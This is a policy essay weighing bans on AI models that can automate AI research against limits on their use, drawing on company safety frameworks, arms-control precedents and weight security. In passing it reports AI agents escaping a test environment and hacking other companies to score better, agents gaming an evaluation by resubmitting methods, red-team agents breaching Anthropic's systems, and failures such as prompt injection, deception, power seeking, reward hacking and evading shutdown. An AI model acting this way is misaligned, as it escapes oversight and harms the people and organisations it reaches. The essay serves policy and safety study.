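Second, a model can act on its own. Aguirre contrasts a pet tiger with a chainsaw, which is dangerous but does nothing until someone picks it up. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former UK defence secretary Des Browne similarly calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent", because it cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down. Browne is writing about superintelligence, and only part of his contrast applies to research-capable models. By definition they can do much of the work of improving AI, but they need not be good at spreading copies of themselves or inclined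 to resist a shutdown.

Danger alone doesn't justify a total ban, since zoos are allowed to keep tigers. Aguirre points out that the law often holds people strictly liable for wild animals and explosives, which means they must pay for any harm even if they were careful. He wants the same rule for the most dangerous AI systems. Strict liability works well when money can make up for the damage and someone is left to claim it. It works poorly for irreversible harm, so the case for a ban is stronger there.

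Smallpox is a closer comparison than dynamite because the virus copies itself and an outbreak could be very hard to reverse. Governments still keep stocks of it, but only in two authorized laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. This precedent supports allowing very few holders rather than none.

Arms control has precedents for both kinds of ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids countries from possessing or using chemical weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, countries have declared 97 production facilities under the convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The protocol on blinding lasers is closer to an activity-based ban, because it forbids using or transferring the weapons but not making them.

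MIRI's own treaty shows that dangerous things don't always have to be eliminated. If the world's AI chips were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement would need much longer to build superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues would keep the chips, because they are useful and inspectors can track them. Model weights are much harder to track, since they fit on a few storage drives. A ban on possessing something is therefore easiest to defend when it could do irreversible harm, people can easily copy and hide it, and they would lose little by giving it up.

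The last condition is the hardest to meet for research-capable models, because the same models write ordinary software. Aguirre replies that society loses less by waiting than it seems, because people could build the systems later, once they knew how to do so safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. He accepts that slower medical progress would be a real loss for people who can't wait for the treatments.

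### Models that already exist

A ban might also come too late. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Agents have since begun to finish research tasks that take a person several hours, so some models above a low capability threshold would already be in everyday commercial use, and others would be free to download. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, each took roughly four to five times as much computing to train as MIRI's treaty would allow for a new model.

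MIRI proposes letting people keep using existing models but banning any further training of them that uses more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from running weights that are already public but can stop large modifications, because those take many chips. The duty in ControlAI's draft to avoid improving listed skills would work similarly.

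A freeze makes sense if today's models are still below the dangerous level, but it leaves the danger in place if they are already above it. Such a model could help design training methods efficient enough to fit under the limit, and governments would then have to carry out the harder inspections that MIRI hopes to avoid. Models could also become more capable without further training, because better instructions and software tools can get more out of the same weights.

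Governments could instead recall models that are already in use. This is fairly easy when customers reach a model over the internet, because the developer can turn off access. The emergency power in ControlAI's draft could force a company to do that. For models that run on other people's computers, Aguirre suggests chips that permit only a set amount of use before they need fresh permission. A regulator could then shut a model down by withholding permission. He says current chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat. Neither version would do much about old chips that lack the controls.

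A recalled model could also be repaired. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands. Research ability would be hard to remove because it depends on the same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful for other work. If a little retraining could restore that ability, the repaired model might still be illegal under their bill.

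The strictest option would be to destroy existing systems, and countries have destroyed powerful weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Destroying AI models would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count warships and warheads, which can't be restored from a backup, but a company could delete a model in front of an inspector and still have a copy elsewhere.

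Destroying a model could still work reasonably well when only a few companies have ever held it, especially if staff who know about hidden copies are willing to report them. It would not work once the public has downloaded the model. If a million people had a copy and 99.9% of them deleted it, a thousand copies would remain, mostly with people willing to break the law. Those people would still need many chips to train a strong successor, so controls on chips would matter more than the order to delete.

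A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the threshold just above the best model that anyone can download, so that the ban applies to the next generation of models but not the current one. This works only if the current generation can't already start the irreversible process that the ban is meant to prevent, and it becomes less likely to work each time someone releases a stronger model.

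## The case for banning the use of AI to improve AI

An activity-based ban avoids the problem of models that already exist, because people could keep every model they have, including downloaded ones. Supporters think it also targets the source of the danger, since a fast, poorly supervised rise in AI power can happen only if a person or an AI does the research.

### Where the harm comes from

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considers how fast AI capabilities could rise. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at hacking than earlier models. In the worst scenarios, advances of that size would come every week or every day, and defenders would have no time to prepare for one before the next arrived. A leading company might also keep its strongest models to itself and gain great power over everyone else.

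A bank that uses a research-capable model only to maintain its own software does not bring the next jump in AI capabilities closer. Taking the model away would be a precaution against what the bank, or someone who stole the model, might do with it.

Banning the abilities needed to automate AI research would also restrict their many other uses. According to IFP, forecasts of automated research usually assume that it requires software engineering and "research taste", which means judging which experiments are worth trying. AI companies already sell software engineering as a product, and research taste would be as useful to a chemist as to an AI researcher. Unless a regulator can separate AI research from these other uses, every business that relies on these abilities would oppose a ban on them, whereas a ban on automated AI research would mostly affect a few AI companies.

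### Alignment research by AI

A capability-based ban could also end work that makes AI safer. The best evidence of what would be lost comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does |
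|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States under pressure something it knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
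| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it. If a separate Claude model found that the code followed the rules, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and an evaluation program scored the result. The agent then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on test data.

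The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the untrained model scored 60% and the trained one scored 80%, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, so an agent could not win by ignoring the difficult tests. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

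For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. But the setup favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 scored methods, and the top scorer among that many usually owes something to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine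 what the agents find.

The main experiments used models that were tiny by commercial standards, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In a follow-up with larger models, agents reduced all ten failures at the same time in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In a second follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

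A more lasting limit is that all ten failures already had good tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that much alignment research is harder to check. AI-run work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave a developer confident that a dangerous model was safe. Even with clear tests, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

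A capability-based ban would have stopped this project if its threshold were low enough to cover Opus 4.8. A higher threshold would have allowed it, but might still rule out the stronger agents that researchers will want for harder problems. An activity-based ban can exempt alignment research regardless of which model researchers use. But the exemption would need careful limits, because the same agents would be doing capabilities research if someone replaced the safety tests with tests of coding skill.

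### From a flat ban to adjustable limits

An early proposal to ban the activity had no such exemption in its headline rule. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) set out ControlAI's plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, which included the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". A critic replied that this would be too unpopular for governments to adopt, or too weak to be useful if they watered it down. He or she also thought it added little protection, and preferred a plan that relied more on reacting to danger as it appeared.

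ControlAI answered that the condition covered only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimization. It did not apply to code that people write, so most software would be unaffected. The counterargument was that training is itself mathematical optimization, so the definition covers nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT.

The rejoinder is right about the systems that matter most. The definition exempts some tools in case 3, such as a program that searches for a good learning rate, which isn't a found system because a person writes it. But a small language model that grades answers is a found system, and the condition would forbid using it to improve another model. A flat ban would also be far more disruptive now than in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code. A company that obeyed one today would have to write almost all its research code by hand.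 ControlAI's more recent draft bill for the UK is looser, since it would let AI do research if a person approves the aims and methods at each stage.

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something much milder in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By 29 July, more than 1,200 people had signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

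The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they turned to government because a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

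The letter is about the speed of development, not about giving up models. It therefore offers some support for regulating the activity, though its signatories work for companies that would lose much more from a ban on their products than from a limit on their research. What it supports is also far weaker than a ban. In the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, MIRI's Nate Soares complains that the letter is too soft. Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge collapsing, it would be closed immediately.

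IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague to be a policy and proposes a more specific version. The first step is to identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing and staff to serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand it. A drug company, for example, might then get computing that would otherwise have gone into designing the next model.

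IFP does not think current automation justifies such a step, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, to write guidelines now so that a plan exists if progress suddenly speeds up. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. This answers the old complaint about *A Narrow Path* fairly well, because the burdens would come only if the danger did. But the proposal depends on thresholds that IFP leaves for others to set, and if officials were still arguing about them when research accelerated, no limit would be in force.

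AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option, which would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a new model straight away, so the public would probably have access to it before the company's researchers could use it to build a successor.

A rule that barred AI researchers from using models less than nine months old would have more effect the faster AI improved. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every nine months, the best model researchers could use would handle tasks half as long as the newest model could. If it doubled every three months, the best permitted model would handle tasks only an eighth as long. A government could also choose a different delay, or ban the use of AI in AI research altogether.

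Another option is to limit how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it proposes requiring companies to publish most of the code and results from the 25%. A company that secretly used this share to strengthen its models would then pay for the work but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

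Limits on use are easier to correct than limits on models. When a regulator tightens a limit on use, a company can stop the affected work the same day. To lower a capability threshold, a regulator would have to recall models that customers already depend on. If it set the threshold too high, dangerous models might spread before it could fix the mistake. But the same flexibility makes a limit on use easier to weaken, and companies would press for that whenever a rival seemed to be catching up.

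### One decision away from use

Under an activity-based ban, companies keep their research-capable models and their chips. A company could therefore start forbidden research immediately, and so could a government that no longer wanted to follow an international agreement. AI Futures Project warns that such an agreement could leave "dry tinder," a large stock of chips that nobody had been using to make AI more capable. If the agreement collapsed, those chips could power very fast AI progress.

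Supporters can reply that a company that decided to break the rule would still need time to build a much stronger model. It would normally have to run many experiments and then a large training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks or months. That would give auditors inside the company time to notice and employees time to report it. This reply is weaker for small experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour on one chip to test an idea, and a company could hide many tests of that size among its ordinary work.

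A capability-based ban would not remove the danger either. A company that gave up its research-capable models would still have the chips, data and staff used to build them, so it could build another. This would probably take months longer than misusing a model it already had. That delay is the main advantage of a capability-based ban over an activity-based one, but it comes with the loss of the products and alignment research that the models could have provided. The delay would matter a great deal if governments could not spot forbidden research until it was well under way, and much less if auditors could catch it in the first few weeks.

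A model might also decide on its own to start forbidden research. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) argues that this is less likely than most people assume, because an AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself, much as humans do. But a model can do harm without wanting to become more powerful. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems because they were trying to score better on a test, and a model might start forbidden research for an equally ordinary reason.

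Theft is a harder objection to answer, because no auditors would be checking how a thief used a stolen model. AI Futures Project says US companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign state. It sees this as another reason to limit research now, since slower progress would leave less to steal while the companies improved their security.

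## The case for combining limits on systems with limits on use

A third position would let people hold models capable of AI research, provided they guard the weights, admit inspectors and report anything that goes wrong. The law would also forbid some uses of these models, above all letting one develop a stronger model by itself. A bank could keep such a model for software maintenance, but it would have to protect the weights from theft even if it had never broken a rule.

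Limits on systems and limits on use each cover a gap in the other. Under a ban on use alone, the authorities can do little about a badly guarded model until someone steals it, and the thief will not obey the ban. Duties on a model's holders apply from the day the model exists. They also help inspectors enforce the ban on use, because inspectors can use a register of research-capable models to decide which companies to watch first.

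Combining the limits also makes a mistaken threshold less harmful. If a regulator wrongly decided that a coding model was research-capable, customers could still use it, whereas a capability-based ban would take it away from them. The developer would pay for extra security and inspections, and customers might notice only a higher price. A regulator could therefore set a low threshold and accept some false alarms.

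### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Each framework sets a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research and requires the company to take certain steps when a model reaches it, much as the combined approach would.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two alternative tests for whether its threshold has been crossed. The first is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation plausibly explains much of the change. If computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3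 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Because the speed test measures the overall pace of progress, it can miss a large contribution from AI. Suppose AI tools doubled the pace while a shortage of chips halved it. The overall pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed unless the models could replace its staff. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest model, that the model met neither condition.

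If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats from staff or the models. It also plans ambitious security projects and risk reports with independent external review. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that its model would not help anyone, including a thief backed by a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unless others do.

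Anthropic's current policy promises to delay development only if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In a close race with even one careless rival, the company may pause but has not committed to doing so. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

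OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the only framework that contains an outright instruction to halt. It has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.

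The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. The halt could be short, because OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may also relax these safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided it says so publicly, stays safer than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

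The same instruction to halt applies to Critical ability in cyberattack. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had this ability, and it cut back its Astra experiments without stopping them. It released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical finding on AI research might likewise delay a model by weeks, and outsiders would have less chance to check that finding. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

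The lower threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies once people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The upper threshold applies when a model *can* do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The company recommends security level 3 for the lower threshold and level 4 for the upper, but does not promise a halt. The levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND, on which level 3 should stop organized criminals and level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers.

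Google DeepMind must judge its safeguards adequate before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but not before developing it further. Further development does depend on security, but the company can meet that condition by deciding that its existing security is good enough, for example because it matches that of its rivals.

All three companies have adopted the duties, but none rules out using a model above the threshold for AI research. They also mostly decide for themselves whether they have met the duties. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic the highest. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" even about pausing development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind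 have since revised their frameworks but still leave themselves much of that discretion. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Limits that depend on who holds the model

Anthropic has also restricted what its customers can do. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. One safeguard detects requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or writing software to train a large model across many machines. Anthropic said in its System Card that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

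Under the original wording of this safeguard, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable less effective in about 0.03% of traffic without telling the user. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologized within two days and made the limit visible. Its apps would now pass a flagged request to an older model and tell the user. In a statement Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it had chosen hidden limits because it could aim them more narrowly. A visible limit has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses.

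The limit did not apply to Anthropic's own research. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else would get access to it. In the full post, which Willison reproduces, Howard argues that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that the leader could not use its position to gain more power. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argues that a company that does should start by limiting its own staff's use of the model.

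Howard's rule would not stop the most capable models from improving. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and laboratory B's scores 90. B may use A's model for research, so it might build one that scores 105. The restriction then passes to B, and A can use B's model to reach 110. Some companies might avoid first place to keep using AI for research, which would slow progress, but they would also have a reason to hide their strongest models.

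Anthropic's rule keeps a powerful research tool away from developers who might be careless with it. But Anthropic chooses which work to exclude, competes with the people doing that work, and exempts itself from the rule. Howard's worry about concentrated power is a good reason not to leave that choice to the leading company. A regulator could instead apply the same limits to a developer and its customers.

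### Digital locks and the tools that break them

US copyright law already treats a tool and its use separately. Section 1201 of title 17 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also forbids making, importing or supplying tools for breaking such locks. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

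- Its maker designed or produced it primarily to break locks.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from breaking locks.
- The supplier markets it for breaking locks, or knowingly works with someone who does.

If legislators copied these conditions into a law on automated AI research, a general coding model would probably meet none of the three. Its developer built it mainly for other work, that work is worth a lot of money, and its advertising need not mention AI research. A product sold as an "automated AI researcher" might meet the marketing condition, but the developer could rename it. The test suits lock-breaking tools because most of them do only one thing, but the duties for general models would have to depend on what a model can do.

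Section 1201 also has a flaw that a law on AI should avoid. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can allow people to break certain locks for lawful purposes, such as repairs. The Librarian cannot make exceptions to the ban on supplying tools, so someone may have permission to break a lock but no lawful way to buy the tool for it. Likewise, an exemption for alignment research would do little to help researchers who could not get access to a research-capable model.

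The comparison fails when copies leak. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the publisher of a hacker magazine to take DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, off its website. Copies had already spread, and people kept sharing them. The film industry could tolerate this because each unlocked DVD cost it little. A single stolen model capable of doing research might do far more damage than every copy of DeCSS if someone with enough chips had it.

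### Uranium enrichment under inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium for power stations. In return, they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting any uranium to weapons. The treaty also sets different rules for different countries, though it favors the leaders, since the five that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them while they negotiated disarmament.

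Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel that is 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To reach weapons grade, at about 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already lawfully done most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

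Governments have argued for decades about how close to a bomb the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country get. Iran reads the treaty's guarantee of peaceful nuclear technology as a right to enrich, and the United States has often denied that this right exists. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1968, the US arms control chief, William Foster, said that enrichment under inspection would not violate it but that a weapons purpose would. (The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on purpose, since it treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their holder intends them for permitted uses.) On Foster's reading, a country can come within weeks of a bomb as long as nobody can prove that it intends to build one. It can then leave the treaty on three months' notice.

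In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on how far it enriched uranium, how much it stored and how many centrifuges it ran. The limits increased the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran went past the limits, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

The IAEA times its inspections according to how long a material would take to turn into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could similarly set an AI company's inspection schedule by how many chips it has. If a training run takes 10,000 chips 90 days, a company with 90,000 chips could finish it in about 10 days, assuming the work divides evenly. Monthly inspections would catch a company with 10,000 chips partway through the run, but could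 miss the larger company's run completely.

Uranium is still much easier to control than software. Inspectors can weigh it as it enters and leaves a plant, so theft leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place. Physics also sets a minimum amount of work for enrichment, while the compute needed to train a model to a given capability keeps falling. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, training that took a year when the government wrote its rule might take four months a year later, even if the company had bought no new chips.

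### A draft rule

A short combined rule could read as follows.

1. **Covered systems.** A model is research-capable if it passes the regulator's tests for doing a substantial part of AI research, either as it stands or after changes that cost less than a set sum. Tools that people link together count as one model.
2. **Duties.** Anyone who holds the weights of a research-capable model must register it, protect the weights against leading state hackers, log the model's work and admit inspectors. The holder must report any theft, forbidden use or unauthorized action within 72 hours. Inspectors visit more often if the holder's chips could train a successor faster.
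3. **Forbidden use.** Nobody, including the developer, may let a research-capable model do capabilities research unless a person approves the aims and methods before each material stage.
4. **Alignment research.** A research-capable model may do alignment research without those approvals if the researchers first give the regulator their plan and the tests they will use to score results. A developer that sells access to the model must sell it to these researchers too.
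5. **Public copies.** Nobody may publish the weights of a research-capable model. If the public can already download them, the duties apply only to people who run the model on more than a set number of chips.
6. **Failure.** A holder that cannot meet the duties must stop running the model and delete the weights.

The clause on linked tools reflects Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company expects models built into larger systems, not a model alone, to speed up AI research. Clause 1 also uses a price to define "easy" modification, which the Sanders-Casar bill leaves undefined.

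| Case | Duties on the holder | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research-capable model doing AI research | Yes | Forbidden for capabilities research, unless a person approves each stage |
| 2. Research-capable model licensed only for other work | Yes | Allowed |
| 3. Narrow tool that people use to improve AI | No, unless linked tools pass the test together | Allowed |
| 4. Neither | No | Allowed |

In case 2, the bank's obligations would depend on how it accessed the model. If it used the model over the internet, the developer would hold the weights and have the duties that come with them, and the bank would only have to obey the limits on use. If the bank ran its own copy, it would have to protect that copy against state hackers, which few banks would consider worth the cost. The rule would therefore tend to reduce the number of organizations holding the weights without reducing the number of customers.

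Chen and colleagues' agents could have run under clause 4, because the researchers had chosen the ten failures and built the tests beforehand. If the work later shifted to capabilities research, the regulator could compare the logs with the original plan. In case 3, a search over learning rates would face no new restrictions. That leaves developers some room to get more out of narrow tools, until the tools together could do the research.

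### Weaknesses of the combination

Under the draft, a developer could raise two kinds of dispute. It could challenge the test that found its model research-capable, and it could claim that a project was alignment research or that a person had approved each stage. A prosecutor would have to win both arguments to prove an offence under clause 3. A regulator could settle the first one early by classifying each model before its developer used it, but would then need to test models quickly enough to avoid delaying every release.

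Strict duties would also favor the largest companies. A university might be able to use a research-capable model but not hold one, so it would depend on companies that could raise prices or withdraw the service for everyone. Howard could fairly object that this concentrates power much as Anthropic's limit on Fable does.

Supporters of a capability-based ban would object that the dangerous models still exist. In the earlier example with invented numbers, ten holders ran a 78% risk of unlicensed research over five years. If the duties cut the yearly chances of theft and misuse from 1% to 0.1% each but left the risk from the model's own goals unchanged, the overall risk would still be about 45%.

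The combined rule depends most on security, and clause 2 may require more of it than any company can provide. Anthropic conceded in its June System Card that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. If Mythos 5 had counted as research-capable, a regulator that enforced clause 2 strictly would have had to order Anthropic to delete it. The combined rule would then work like a capability-based ban until security improved. A regulator could grant extensions instead, but during that time the model would be little harder to steal than under a ban on use alone.

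## Whether a licence contains the danger of theft, misuse or a model's own goals

A licence for a research-capable model can fail because someone steals the model, because the licence holder misuses it, or because the model does something nobody asked for. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Regulators have remedies short of a ban, mainly better security, limits on chips and closer supervision. How well these work depends heavily on who the thief or licence holder is.

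### How well companies guard their weights

Level 5, the top of RAND's security scale, is meant to withstand the most capable states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers set the levels by listing 38 ways to attack a company's weights and estimating how feasible each was. The institute adds that even the best current practice at AI companies falls short of level 5.

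Most companies appear to be well below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading ones at about level 3, which is too low to stop states. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few might be starting on level 4. Companies don't publish their levels, so both figures are outsiders' estimates. IFP thinks well-resourced hackers working for a state can steal weights today. It expects foreign governments to prioritise stealing a model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train models of their own.

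Two security failures came to light in October 2026, but there is no sign that anyone took model weights in either case. The first was at OpenAI, where a recording device was found behind a conference room television on 30 September. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and officials allege that the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng later reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

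If the allegation is true, the target was what researchers know. RAND considers such insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organization. Weights are files on particular machines, while a better training method might be in a chat message, a slide and the memories of 30 engineers. Someone who learned the method and had the chips could train a research-capable model without stealing one. Neither a licence nor a ban on holding such models does much about this, though a company forbidden to build them would probably discover fewer methods worth stealing.

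The second failure was at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under a program that invites outsiders to test them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in less than 12 hours the agents found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems through software from other suppliers. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached model weights or source code, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

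Anthropic's account is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the weights are better defended than the payroll. But a startup working under the rules of a testing program is a weak proxy for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend years on an attack and would not report what it found.

Some thefts are also easier to undo than others. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut the group off by closing an account, which would not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights.

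### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the developer's systems. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale.

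Reuters reported in November that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to America's lead, but the estimate comes from the companies that lose most from distillation.

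Under a licensing system, an ordinary customer can steal a model's capabilities. A company could obtain a licence to use a research-capable model for software maintenance, ask it millions of programming questions and sell the answers to a developer abroad, who could train a copy on them. The copy might be much worse at research than the original, because answers about routine programming contain little information about which experiments are worth running. But it could still be good at programming, which is a large part of AI research.

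Chip controls help somewhat against distillation. IFP says a small model gains less from it than a large one does, so a developer short of chips benefits less from training on another model's answers. The original model's developer could also check for customers whose questions resemble a training set, or keep its best research models off the market. Withholding those models would prevent distillation almost as well as a ban, but only a few companies would then have the strongest models.

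### What a thief could do with a few chips

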